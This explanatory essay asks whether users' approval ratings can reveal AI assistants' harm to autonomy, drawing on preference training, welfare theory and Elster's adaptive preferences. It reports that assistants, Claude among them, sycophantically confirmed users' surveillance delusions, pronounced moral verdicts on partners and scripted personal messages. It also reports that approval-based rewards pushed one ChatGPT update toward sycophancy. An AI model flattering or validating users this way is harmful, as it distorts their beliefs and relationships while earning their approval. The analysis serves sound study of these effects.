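# Adaptive preferences and whether users' approval ratings can reveal AI assistants' harm to autonomy

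## What does a user's approval rating measure?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that converses in ordinary language and answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks on request. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Most assistants invite users to rate their replies, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. An approval rating is a user's explicit verdict on one reply or a whole conversation. Companies use these ratings to monitor their assistants and sometimes to train them.

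People also bring assistants questions about their own lives, such as whether a friend has wronged them, whether to leave a partner, or what to write to an ex. A reply can leave them with a false picture of the situation, a moral verdict they did not work out themselves, or a message that does not express what they care about. These are harms to autonomy, roughly a person's government of their own life. Users may not mark such conversations down, because the conversation may have changed the beliefs and wishes on which they base their rating. A similar difficulty arises with adaptive preferences, which people have because of limits on what is, or seems, available to them. Someone who has stopped wanting what is out of reach will report being content, and it is unclear how much that report shows about how well they are doing.

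### How companies collect ratings

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 of them collected feedback on those features. Thumbs were the most common format, often with a follow-up form that offered preset complaints and a box for comments. Developers nearly always asked for negative feedback, and asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. The preset complaints always covered quality, such as relevance and accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offence.

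Users disagree about what a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates. Frik and colleagues interviewed 13 eBay customers who tried out a prototype. Even when a feature produced a single item, some thought the thumbs rated that item and others thought they rated the whole feature. Some participants who were asked to imagine a serious problem, such as a potentially harmful reply, at first ignored the thumbs and looked elsewhere for a way to report it. Interviews with 13 customers of one company can't establish how common this behavior is. But if it is widespread, even harms that users notice may never appear in the thumbs data.

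Ratings are also rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found thumbs ratings on about 0.6 per cent of turns and in about 2 per cent of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of messages in Meta's chatbot had a heart reaction. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and talk of a bond with the AI, and users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains characters for social chat, reports that users likewise tended to press thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good-nights. They often skipped it when the assistant asked an early clarifying question, so a question that improved the final answer often got no thumbs-up of its own. Ratings also differ in how much they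 cover. The Claude ratings analysed in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) apply to entire conversations.

### How ratings enter training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe for training on human feedback. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

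A reward model of this sort is often called a preference model. In the usual set-up an annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The preference model gives each reply a score r, and developers fit the scores, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's characters, so that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split, and if A leads by two points, it predicts that A wins about 88 per cent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would change no prediction. The scores therefore rank replies against each other and have no zero point below which a reply harms somebody.

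Thumbs ratings are used differently in training because a user normally rates one reply without seeing an alternative. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart, and used that probability as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nie and colleagues built a similar predictor for thumbs-up but judged it too biased to optimise directly, so they used it only to help pick replies for the training set. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward signal based on thumbs in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw that update three days after release because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and affirmed users more than was warranted. OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings when it tests a new model on a small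 number of users, so ratings can affect which model the company releases even when they are not used in training.

Preference training is one influence among several, since developers also train on examples of good answers, tasks with checkable solutions and material generated from written specifications of good behaviour. Lambert calls the reward signal in preference training "at best a proxy objective", which leaves open what a thumbs-up is a proxy for.

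### Three readings of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user asks for help with a message to a former partner, receives a warm and confident draft, and presses thumbs-up. The rating may mean that the user enjoyed reading the kind reply, preferred it to another, perhaps colder or more hesitant one, or judged that the exchange had done them good. Any of these can easily be true without the others. A user can enjoy flattery while thinking it useless, and can prefer the less bad of two poor answers without believing that either helped.

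There is some evidence that approval ratings measure pleasure. Han and colleagues warn that their model for predicting heart reactions, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow dimension that mainly captures positive tone. They also note that users seldom reward a refusal, even when refusing was right. These findings may not fully apply to thumbs ratings, because a heart is a more emotional gesture than a thumb. The view that ratings measure preferences fits side-by-side comparisons, which some companies also run, better than it fits the thumbs button, where users have nothing to compare.

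Benefit is the hardest thing for a user to judge, because the benefit or damage often comes later. The user in the example rates the draft before sending it. Han and colleagues did check whether ratings were linked to a longer-term outcome, whether new users were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5 per cent higher odds. Coming back suggests that people find the product worth using, but people also go back to things that do them no good, and the correlation doesn't show which is happening.

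### What each theory of welfare would need a rating to track

Which of these attitudes matters depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, which makes the pleasure reading the relevant one. But to measure welfare, a rating would have to track pleasure over the user's life, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects only about a minute of it. A draft that soothes the user tonight but starts a month of quarrels may well lower their welfare on this view too.

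Desire theories identify welfare with getting what one wants. One of them, subjective welfarism, holds that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of that person's own preferences, and it is the view most favorable to using approval ratings as a measure of welfare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most work on aligning AI with human values rests on a related assumption, that preferences represent those values adequately. They object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and revise them.

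Even if a desire theory of welfare is right, a user can give a thumbs-up to a response that didn't benefit them. A desire is satisfied only if the world is the way the person wants it to be, so a user who wants to know where they stand with a landlord and receives a reassuring falsehood has not got what they wanted, however pleased they are. Many desire theorists also don't count every desire at face value. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Cases like his are a reason to count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. On that version of the theory, a rating tracks welfare only if the user would still give it after learning everything relevant about the exchange.

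Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and, on some lists, autonomy, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A rating can track gains and losses in these goods only where users recognise the change and care about it. Critics find such theories elitist. Some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, which says the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Under the hybrid, a sincere thumbs-down would be evidence that the user did not benefit, but a thumbs-up would not be enough to show that they did.

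Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI system that follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour will sometimes serve choices that harm them, because people sometimes choose out of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future.

### Autonomy and the fox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by considerations and desires that belong to one's authentic self and do not simply come from outside. Most definitions require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and authenticity, meaning that the motives are the person's own. Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes a motive one's own.

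On procedural accounts, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it arose and whether the person endorses it on reflection, whatever its content. Substantive accounts restrict what a person can autonomously desire, or what sort of life the desire can support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* illustrates the dispute with the Deferential Wife, a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems to embrace the role without reservation, so she counts as autonomous on some procedural accounts. On a strong substantive account she does not, because nobody can autonomously prefer subservience. Weaker substantive accounts require only some attitude towards oneself, such as self-respect.

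Both approaches have a known weakness. For proceduralists, the problem is that whatever shaped a desire may also have shaped the reflection that endorses it. Substantive theorists risk counting a life as autonomous only if they approve of it. Suppose a user has an assistant write every message to a new partner and is glad of it. A proceduralist would ask how the user came to want this and whether they would still want it after looking honestly at how the desire arose. A substantive theorist may object to handing over that part of a life at all.

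Adaptive preferences raise the same problem. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that he does not want them. His new preference fits his situation and he feels no frustration, but it would be odd to conclude that he lost nothing. The social theorist Jon Elster took the fox as his model and objected to the unconscious process that changed the preference. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about women resigned to abuse by their husbands, and was concerned instead with what they had learned to do without through a lifetime of habit.

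### When a rating is a welfare signal

A welfare signal is an observable measure whose value changes how likely it is that a person has been benefited or harmed. For harm the condition is exact. Let H be the event that a conversation harmed the user, and R the rating. R carries information about H only if

P(H | R) ≠ P(H).

By Bayes' theorem, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is evidence about whether a conversation harmed the user only if harmed and unharmed users approve at different rates. Researchers can compare those rates if they have an independent way to identify harmful conversations.

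In an invented example, 1 per cent of rated conversations harm the user, and unharmed users approve 80 per cent of the time.

| Approval among harmed users | Chance of harm after a thumbs-up | Chance of harm after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (ratings fall with harm) | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 80% (ratings unrelated to harm) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% (ratings rise with harm) | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Ratings will tend to fall with harm if users notice the harm and dislike it. Sharma and colleagues write that ratings should reflect the features they were looking for if those features were "salient and aversive". Even then the signal may be weak, since in the first row 97 per cent of thumbs-down still come from conversations that did no harm. Ratings will be unrelated to harm if they depend on something else, such as tone, and the harm happens out of the user's sight or after the rating. Ratings will rise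 with harm if the features that cause it also please users, as when an assistant confirms a suspicion that it should have questioned. OpenAI concluded from its withdrawn update that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so this last possibility is serious.

A rating that rises with harm still meets the definition. An analyst who knew about this relationship could treat high approval as a sign of harm, so the rating would be more useful for monitoring than one unrelated to harm. But it would be the worst kind of rating to train on, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever earns approval, and so towards harm. Approval may also rise with some kinds of harm and fall with others, in which case an average over all of them could show no relationship.

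An association between ratings and harm also does not prove that users like or dislike the harm itself. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. If harm is concentrated in uses that people rate highly anyway, harmful conversations will score well whatever users think of the harm. Differences in who leaves a rating can have the same effect. Imagine 1,000 harmed users and 1,000 unharmed ones, with 600 in each group content. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating regardless of mood, both groups show 60 per cent approval. But if the discontented users in the harmed group are half as likely to leave one, perhaps because they have closed the app, that group gives six thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, which is 75 per cent approval, even though its members are no more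 content than the unharmed users.

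## Do users rate disempowering conversations highly?

The largest dataset on this question comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and colleagues (ICML 2026) searched for conversations that could have harmed a user's autonomy and checked how users had rated them. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. A thumbs-up was much less common when a user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. Both results depend a good deal on how the researchers selected the conversations.

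### What counts as disempowering

Sharma and colleagues count a person as situationally disempowered in so far as

1. they hold false beliefs about the world,
2. they make value judgements that do not reflect what they care about, or
3. they act against their own values.

A conversation with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions. The researchers' example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince this person that the forest, which has endangered species, is degraded scrubland. It might get the facts right but push them to rank economic needs above the environment, against their own values. Or the person might understand the facts and value the forest but, because they are short of time, ask the assistant to draft a comment that misstates their position.

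The researchers define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for themselves. An assistant can therefore disempower someone even by supplying good values. This view is close to a procedural theory of autonomy.

The definition also doesn't treat a lack of options as disempowerment, so a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as situationally empowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see their situation clearly, judge or act. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they own a GPS is not disempowered by that loss. Deferring to someone else doesn't count in itself either, since adults sometimes choose to do so.

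A transcript rarely reveals a user's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the three distortions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves. Actualised disempowerment means that the transcript shows signs that a distortion occurred, such as a user reporting that they acted on a false belief.

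The researchers graded each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential is moderate when the assistant validates questionable beliefs and severe when it confirms delusions or makes up information. Value judgement distortion potential is moderate when a user regularly treats the assistant as the arbiter of right and wrong, and severe when they systematically hand moral judgement over to it. Action distortion potential is moderate when a user keeps asking what to do about some significant decisions, and severe when they hand over many decisions in different parts of life.

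### How the researchers found the conversations

The main sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation for the three kinds of disempowerment potential and for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs of actualised disempowerment. To protect privacy, the researchers read model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

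To check Opus's grades, a person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. The researchers drew these from the feedback data and deliberately included extra severe cases. Opus gave the same grade as the person in 74 per cent of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96 per cent. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The one-level difference between mild and moderate also decides whether a conversation enters the ratings analysis. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

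### How common these conversations are

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of the December conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgement distortion potential and about 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. If Opus had wrongly given the severe grade for reality distortion to only one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up most of the reported cases, and checking 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. But if the reported rate is about right, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

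The risk varies widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5 per cent. The figure was roughly 5 per cent each for health and wellness and for society and culture. Software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use, was below 1 per cent.

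These figures describe Claude models from late 2025, and assistants have changed since then. In a later study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where users sought guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It then trained Claude on synthetic examples of relationship advice, and the rate in conversations about relationships was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion potential most often arose through sycophantic validation, though sycophancy is not the same as disempowerment potential.

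Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, it agreed with a belief the user already held or spoke with unwarranted confidence about something it could not know, such as another person's thoughts. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Claude gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' theories grew as the conversation went on. In value judgement cases, Claude mostly judged people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner toxic or narcissistic. In typical action cases, it wrote complete scripts for messages to partners or family, sometimes with instructions on when to send them.

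In all three kinds of conversation, users usually asked the assistant to tell them whether they were wrong, what they should do or what they should say, and they seldom objected to the answer. A thumbs-up in such a conversation may simply mean that the assistant did what the user asked.

### Ratings of conversations with disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a different sample of 563,612 Claude conversations, which users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for reality, value judgement and action distortion alike. The researchers show these rates in a chart but describe them in the text only as above the baseline. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the difference is at most about 20 percentage points.

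Most of the conversations behind this result were probably moderate cases. In the December sample, about one in six conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential was severe, and for action distortion potential it was about one in fifty. Many of the moderate action cases may have involved no harm. Someone who keeps asking what to do about a difficult landlord, and gets sensible answers that they would endorse on reflection, has some reason to be pleased. The high ratings therefore show that users like a type of conversation in which harm is more likely, but they don't show that users like being harmed.

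The mix of topics is unlikely to explain the result. Users may rate some kinds of conversation more highly whatever the assistant does, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic area. They had considered adjusting for topic, but because the pattern was consistent, they reported only the overall figures.

A second explanation is timing, which a single baseline for the whole period does not account for. Average approval rose from about 78 per cent between October 2024 and May 2025 to about 83 per cent from June onwards. Disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May, so conversations with it came disproportionately from months in which users gave more thumbs-up overall. If all of these conversations had come from June or later, they would have scored about three points above the baseline even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. If they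 were twice as common in the later months as in the earlier ones, the difference would be about one point.

The grading instructions may also have produced part of the gap. Opus was told to treat a lack of pushback as a sign of severe reality distortion potential, and to treat a user who kept a critical stance as engaging appropriately. In value judgement cases, a pattern of accepting the assistant's verdicts also counted towards a severe grade. So the grades partly measure whether the user went along with the assistant. A user who argues with the assistant is less likely to end up in the group with potential, and presumably also less likely to press thumbs-up.

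Sharma and colleagues also ran a less direct test, comparing each topic's monthly share of rated conversations with the share of those conversations that had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The two rose and fell together for mental health (a correlation of 0.92) and moved in opposite directions for software development (−0.92). This adds little evidence because there were only about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that both rise steadily over that period will be highly correlated. The researchers also note that positive correlations could appear even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, provided they disliked it less in some topics than in others.

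### Why regretted conversations score badly

The pattern changes for actualised disempowerment. The table combines the prevalence figures from December with the ratings from the feedback sample.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Ratings with potential | Actualised cases | Ratings when actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | about 0.5% | above baseline | 0.048% | above baseline |
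| Value judgement | about 0.5% | above baseline | none found | well below baseline |
| Action | about 0.9% | above baseline | 0.018% | well below baseline |

The low ratings for action distortion follow almost directly from how the researchers defined an actualised case. Opus could count one only if the user had done something specific because of the assistant and had also either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action did not reflect their own judgement. In typical cases, users had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me", which made a thumbs-up unlikely.

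Anthropic's summary is too broad in stating that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on Claude's output. The low ratings come from users who acted and then expressed regret in the conversation. This group would not include someone who sent a message Claude scripted, damaged a friendship and never connected the two, or someone who regretted the message a week later but didn't return to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actualised cases as a probable lower bound.

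For reality distortion, regret was only one of several signs. A conversation also qualified if the user acted on a false belief that the assistant had encouraged, or said that the assistant had convinced them of it. In one sample phrase from the grading instructions, the user thanks the assistant for opening their eyes. People who write such things will usually be pleased with the conversation, so the definition helps explain the high ratings for reality distortion, just as the definition of action distortion helps explain the low ratings for that category.

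But the reality distortion cases show that a person can be harmed and remain satisfied. In one group of about 50, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, secret surveillance or the hidden feelings of someone they were attracted to. Some cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble, isolation and damage to health, yet most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. As far as the transcripts show, they had no complaint because they did not think anything had gone wrong.

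The evidence on value judgements is the weakest. Opus found no actualised cases in the December sample, and the researchers could find no clear example to test their instructions on. The low ratings in the feedback sample therefore rest on labels that nobody had checked against a confirmed case. To count, a user also had to adopt a moral view from the assistant and later disown it because the assistant had influenced them. Someone who adopted the assistant's harsh judgement of their sister and still holds it would not count, although that may be the more serious distortion.

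Conversations with action distortion potential score above the baseline, even though those with actualised action distortion score far below it, because regret is rare. In the December sample, only about 2 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential contained regret, too few to lower the average much.

The timing of a rating also matters. Each transcript in the ratings analysis ends with the response that the user rated, so users who voiced regret had already sent the script and seen what happened. Most people who ask for a script probably rate it, if at all, when they receive it. The same user might have given a thumbs-up at that point and a thumbs-down the next day, after the recipient replied.

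### What the Claude ratings leave open

The feedback data include only conversations that users chose to rate, and these are not typical. Actualised reality distortion occurred in about 1 per cent of rated conversations in August 2025, roughly twenty times its rate in ordinary use that December. The months and models differ, but the gap is large. Anthropic suggests that people are more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad. If so, the feedback data contain too many delighted or angry users and too few who were mildly misled and thought nothing of it.

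A rating of a whole conversation also can't show which part the user liked. Many conversations with severe disempowerment potential had dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Someone might have valued the company late at night, or practical help with a form, and cared little about the assistant's verdict on their husband halfway through. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A user who gave a script a thumbs-up might have been just as happy with a reply that first asked what they wanted to say. When the researchers used a preference model to compare alternative replies, it did not strongly favor the disempowering ones.

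Answering this would require an experiment that randomly gave different replies to similar people with similar problems and asked each person to rate the reply they received.

### A randomised comparison

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for advice that takes the user's side in a personal conflict. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

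The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum readers' verdict against them. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved of their conduct. The sycophantic assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

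The table shows how participants who received the sycophantic replies differed from those who received the critical ones. Both groups answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 points | +0.90 points | +0.46 points |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
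| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also trusted the AI more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effect appeared in participants' answers on the scales and in the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

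This design avoids several problems with the Claude data. Participants were randomly assigned a reply, so differences in topic, timing or character cannot explain the results. Everyone gave a rating, including people who would never press a thumbs button. The results therefore show that siding with users raises ratings and makes users more certain they are right. A company that saw only the ratings would conclude that the sycophantic version was better.

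In the experiment on the source of the reply, participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher, and trusted it more, when they believed a person had written it. But their belief about the source didn't significantly change how far the reply affected their sense of being in the right or their willingness to make amends. This suggests that ratings can change while influence stays the same, so a low rating doesn't show that a reply had no effect on the person who gave it.

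Some participants described the sycophantic replies as objective, fair or honest, so they don't seem to have thought they were giving up accuracy for comfort. Cheng and colleagues also found that these replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may partly explain the participants' descriptions, since someone who never hears the other side has little reason to suspect that the advice is one-sided.

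It is less clear how far this amounts to harm. In the imagined disputes, the forum's readers had independently judged the person to be in the wrong, so a stronger belief in being right was probably a mistake. No one had independently judged the real conflicts in the third experiment, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the exchange, not what people did afterwards, and a single session can't show whether repeated use changes what people want from an assistant.

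The experiments also had no neutral group. Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so the results cannot show how much of the gap in ratings came from liking endorsement and how much from disliking disapproval. Part of the difference in judgement may likewise have arisen because critical replies made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues looked into using neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval, so an assistant that tries to stay out of a quarrel may still leave its user feeling vindicated.

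The experiments are most relevant to two of the three kinds of distortion because they concern what people believe about a conflict and how they judge their own part in it. They did not test scripts or delegated decisions, so the only evidence that users approve of those comes from the Claude ratings, which have complications of their own.

### How much a single rating tells

Even if users do prefer disempowering conversations on average, a single thumbs-up is very weak evidence of harm. In an invented example, 2 per cent of rated conversations are harmful. Users give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of these and to 85 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' theorem,

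P(harm | thumbs-up) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.85) ≈ 2.1%

P(harm | thumbs-down) = (0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.15) ≈ 1.3%

Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 are harmful, and 180 of those have a thumbs-up. The chance of harm is 2 per cent overall, 2.1 per cent for conversations with a thumbs-up and 1.3 per cent for those with a thumbs-down. A company that read only the 1,490 conversations with a thumbs-down would find only 20 of the 200 harmful ones. Reading the thumbs-up conversations instead would hardly be more efficient, because the company would have to read 8,510 to find the other 180.

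The same five-point gap would be easy to detect in a large sample. A sample of 500,000 ratings would include 10,000 harmful conversations, and the margin of error on their thumbs-up rate would be well under one point. Researchers can therefore be confident that harmful conversations score higher as a group, even though a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a single rating about whether that conversation was harmful.

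In the Claude data, knowing that a conversation received a thumbs-up can only slightly raise the chance that it had disempowerment potential. Of all rated conversations, 79.8 per cent received a thumbs-up, so even if every conversation with potential did, the chance would be multiplied by only 1 / 0.798, or about 1.25. A starting chance of 2 per cent could rise to at most 2.5 per cent.

Whether harmful conversations are rated higher or lower than harmless ones also depends on how common each kind of harm is. Suppose that, in the invented example, users already regret one in ten of the harmful conversations and give a thumbs-up to only 40 per cent of those, but still give one to 90 per cent of the rest. The thumbs-up rate for harmful conversations is then 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 per cent, the same as for harmless ones. Ratings would then carry no information about whether a conversation was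 harmful, although a thumbs-down would still be evidence that the user regretted it.

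## What does Elster's account predict about satisfied users?

The Claude ratings suggest that people can be content with conversations that distorted their beliefs. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) described how people become content with less than they once wanted, and his account implies that such contentment should fade under certain conditions. The philosopher Ben Colburn later argued that Elster had not explained why this process harms autonomy. Colburn's revision also predicts what happens when people discover why they approved of something.

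### The problem for utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. Elster asks why this should be the standard if people adjust their wants to whatever is possible. If someone fenced off the grapes, a utilitarian would count no loss to the fox, who thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his indifference can't justify the fence. Elster makes this argument in chapter III of his book and, in a slightly different form, in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams.

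In a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton considers the extreme case. If desires always adapted completely, any policy would satisfy people, and a utilitarian would have no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, if users came to like whichever of two versions of an assistant they had, both would get high approval ratings, and the ratings would not help a company choose between them.

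### How wants adapt

Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and Elster argues that this tension sets off something like a drive. He compares it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, a tendency to bring conflicting attitudes into line. The person ends up wanting less without deciding to or noticing the change, which happens, in Elster's phrase, "behind my back".

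People usually adapt by lowering their opinion of what they cannot have. A man in an imperfect marriage, for instance, may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him. People also tend to adapt too far and can end up wanting less than they could get, partly because they adapt to what they believe is possible, which may be less than what is possible. Adaptation is reversible because it depends on the person's situation, which can change back.

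Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, suggests that in Elster's examples the desire never goes away. People get into the habit of thinking about the object's defects, and cover their desire with dislike or scorn. If the lover or the promotion becomes available, they easily drop the dislike and admit that they always wanted it. This would explain both the overshooting and the reversibility, and it suggests that the change back should be quick.

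### Changes of mind that are not adaptation

Elster distinguishes adaptation from processes that resemble it, the most important of which is learning. He considers a farm worker who would rather stay in the countryside than earn more in the city, but moves and comes to prefer city life. Returning to the farm will bring back the old preference if the worker has merely got used to the city, but will not by itself do so if the worker has learned what the city is like. Elster thinks society should give more weight to the preferences of people who know both options. By the same reasoning, praise for an assistant should count for more when it comes from a user who has also taken similar problems to friends or a counsellor.

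Addiction makes this test less reliable, because addictive preferences can also be hard to reverse. The economist Mongin (1991) describes a farmer who once worked in the city and returns to the countryside out of nostalgia, and asks whether the farmer is well informed about both ways of life or addicted to one of them. The same question applies to a user who tries other sources of advice and comes back to the assistant.

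In precommitment, a person restricts their own options on purpose. Elster observes that some couples marry to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. Their preference for staying together causes the restriction. Adaptation works in the opposite direction, with the restriction causing the preference. Precommitment can also lead to adaptation, since a couple who married for this reason may later stay in love partly because leaving is hard. Similarly, someone who resolves to discuss their marriage only with an assistant and not with friends risks coming to prefer the assistant partly because they have given up the alternative.

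Elster distinguishes adaptation, which originates in the person who adapts, from manipulation by other people. He argues that oppressed subjects become content with little because constant frustration would be intolerable to them. Some writers have concluded that rulers produce this contentment, since they benefit from it, but Elster replies that the benefit does not explain it. A company may likewise gain from contented users without having caused their contentment. But if an assistant's flattery raises a user's opinion of its advice, the cause lies outside the user, so the change is not adaptation in Elster's sense, whether or not anyone intended it.

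Elster also distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking, which changes a person's beliefs about the facts but not their values. An employee who misses a promotion may decide that their superiors fear their ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job is not worth having, which is adaptation. The fable blurs this distinction because the fox decides that the grapes are sour, which is a belief about the facts.

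Elster finds adaptive preferences hardest to distinguish from character planning. In character planning, a person sees that they are frustrated, understands why, and deliberately sets out to want something else, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers advised. Elster thinks this can make people happier without reducing their autonomy. A user who knows they can't afford a therapist and decides to make the best of an AI assistant might be doing this.

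Elster suggests that planners usually raise their opinion of what they have, whereas people who adapt lower their opinion of what they lack. Mongin points out that economists cannot easily express this difference in ordinary utility theory, because it has no absolute zero. Preference models have the same limitation. If a user ranks an assistant's advice above a friend's, the ranking does not show whether the user has come to think more of the assistant or less of the friend.

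### Judging the Industrial Revolution

Elster's main example is whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British population. Historians usually compare wages, mortality and employment. Elster adds that people's wants may have changed along with their circumstances. He imagines three states of society and two sets of wants, one from before industrialisation and one from after it. The figures below are invented to fit his assumptions.

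| State of society | Total satisfaction by pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction by industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 4 |
| Industrial, as it was | 8 | 6 |
| Industrial, with benefits more widely shared | 7 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the society they like best, and their satisfaction is 10. Afterwards it is only 6, and they want a fairer society that they do not have. Going back would lower their satisfaction further, to 4.

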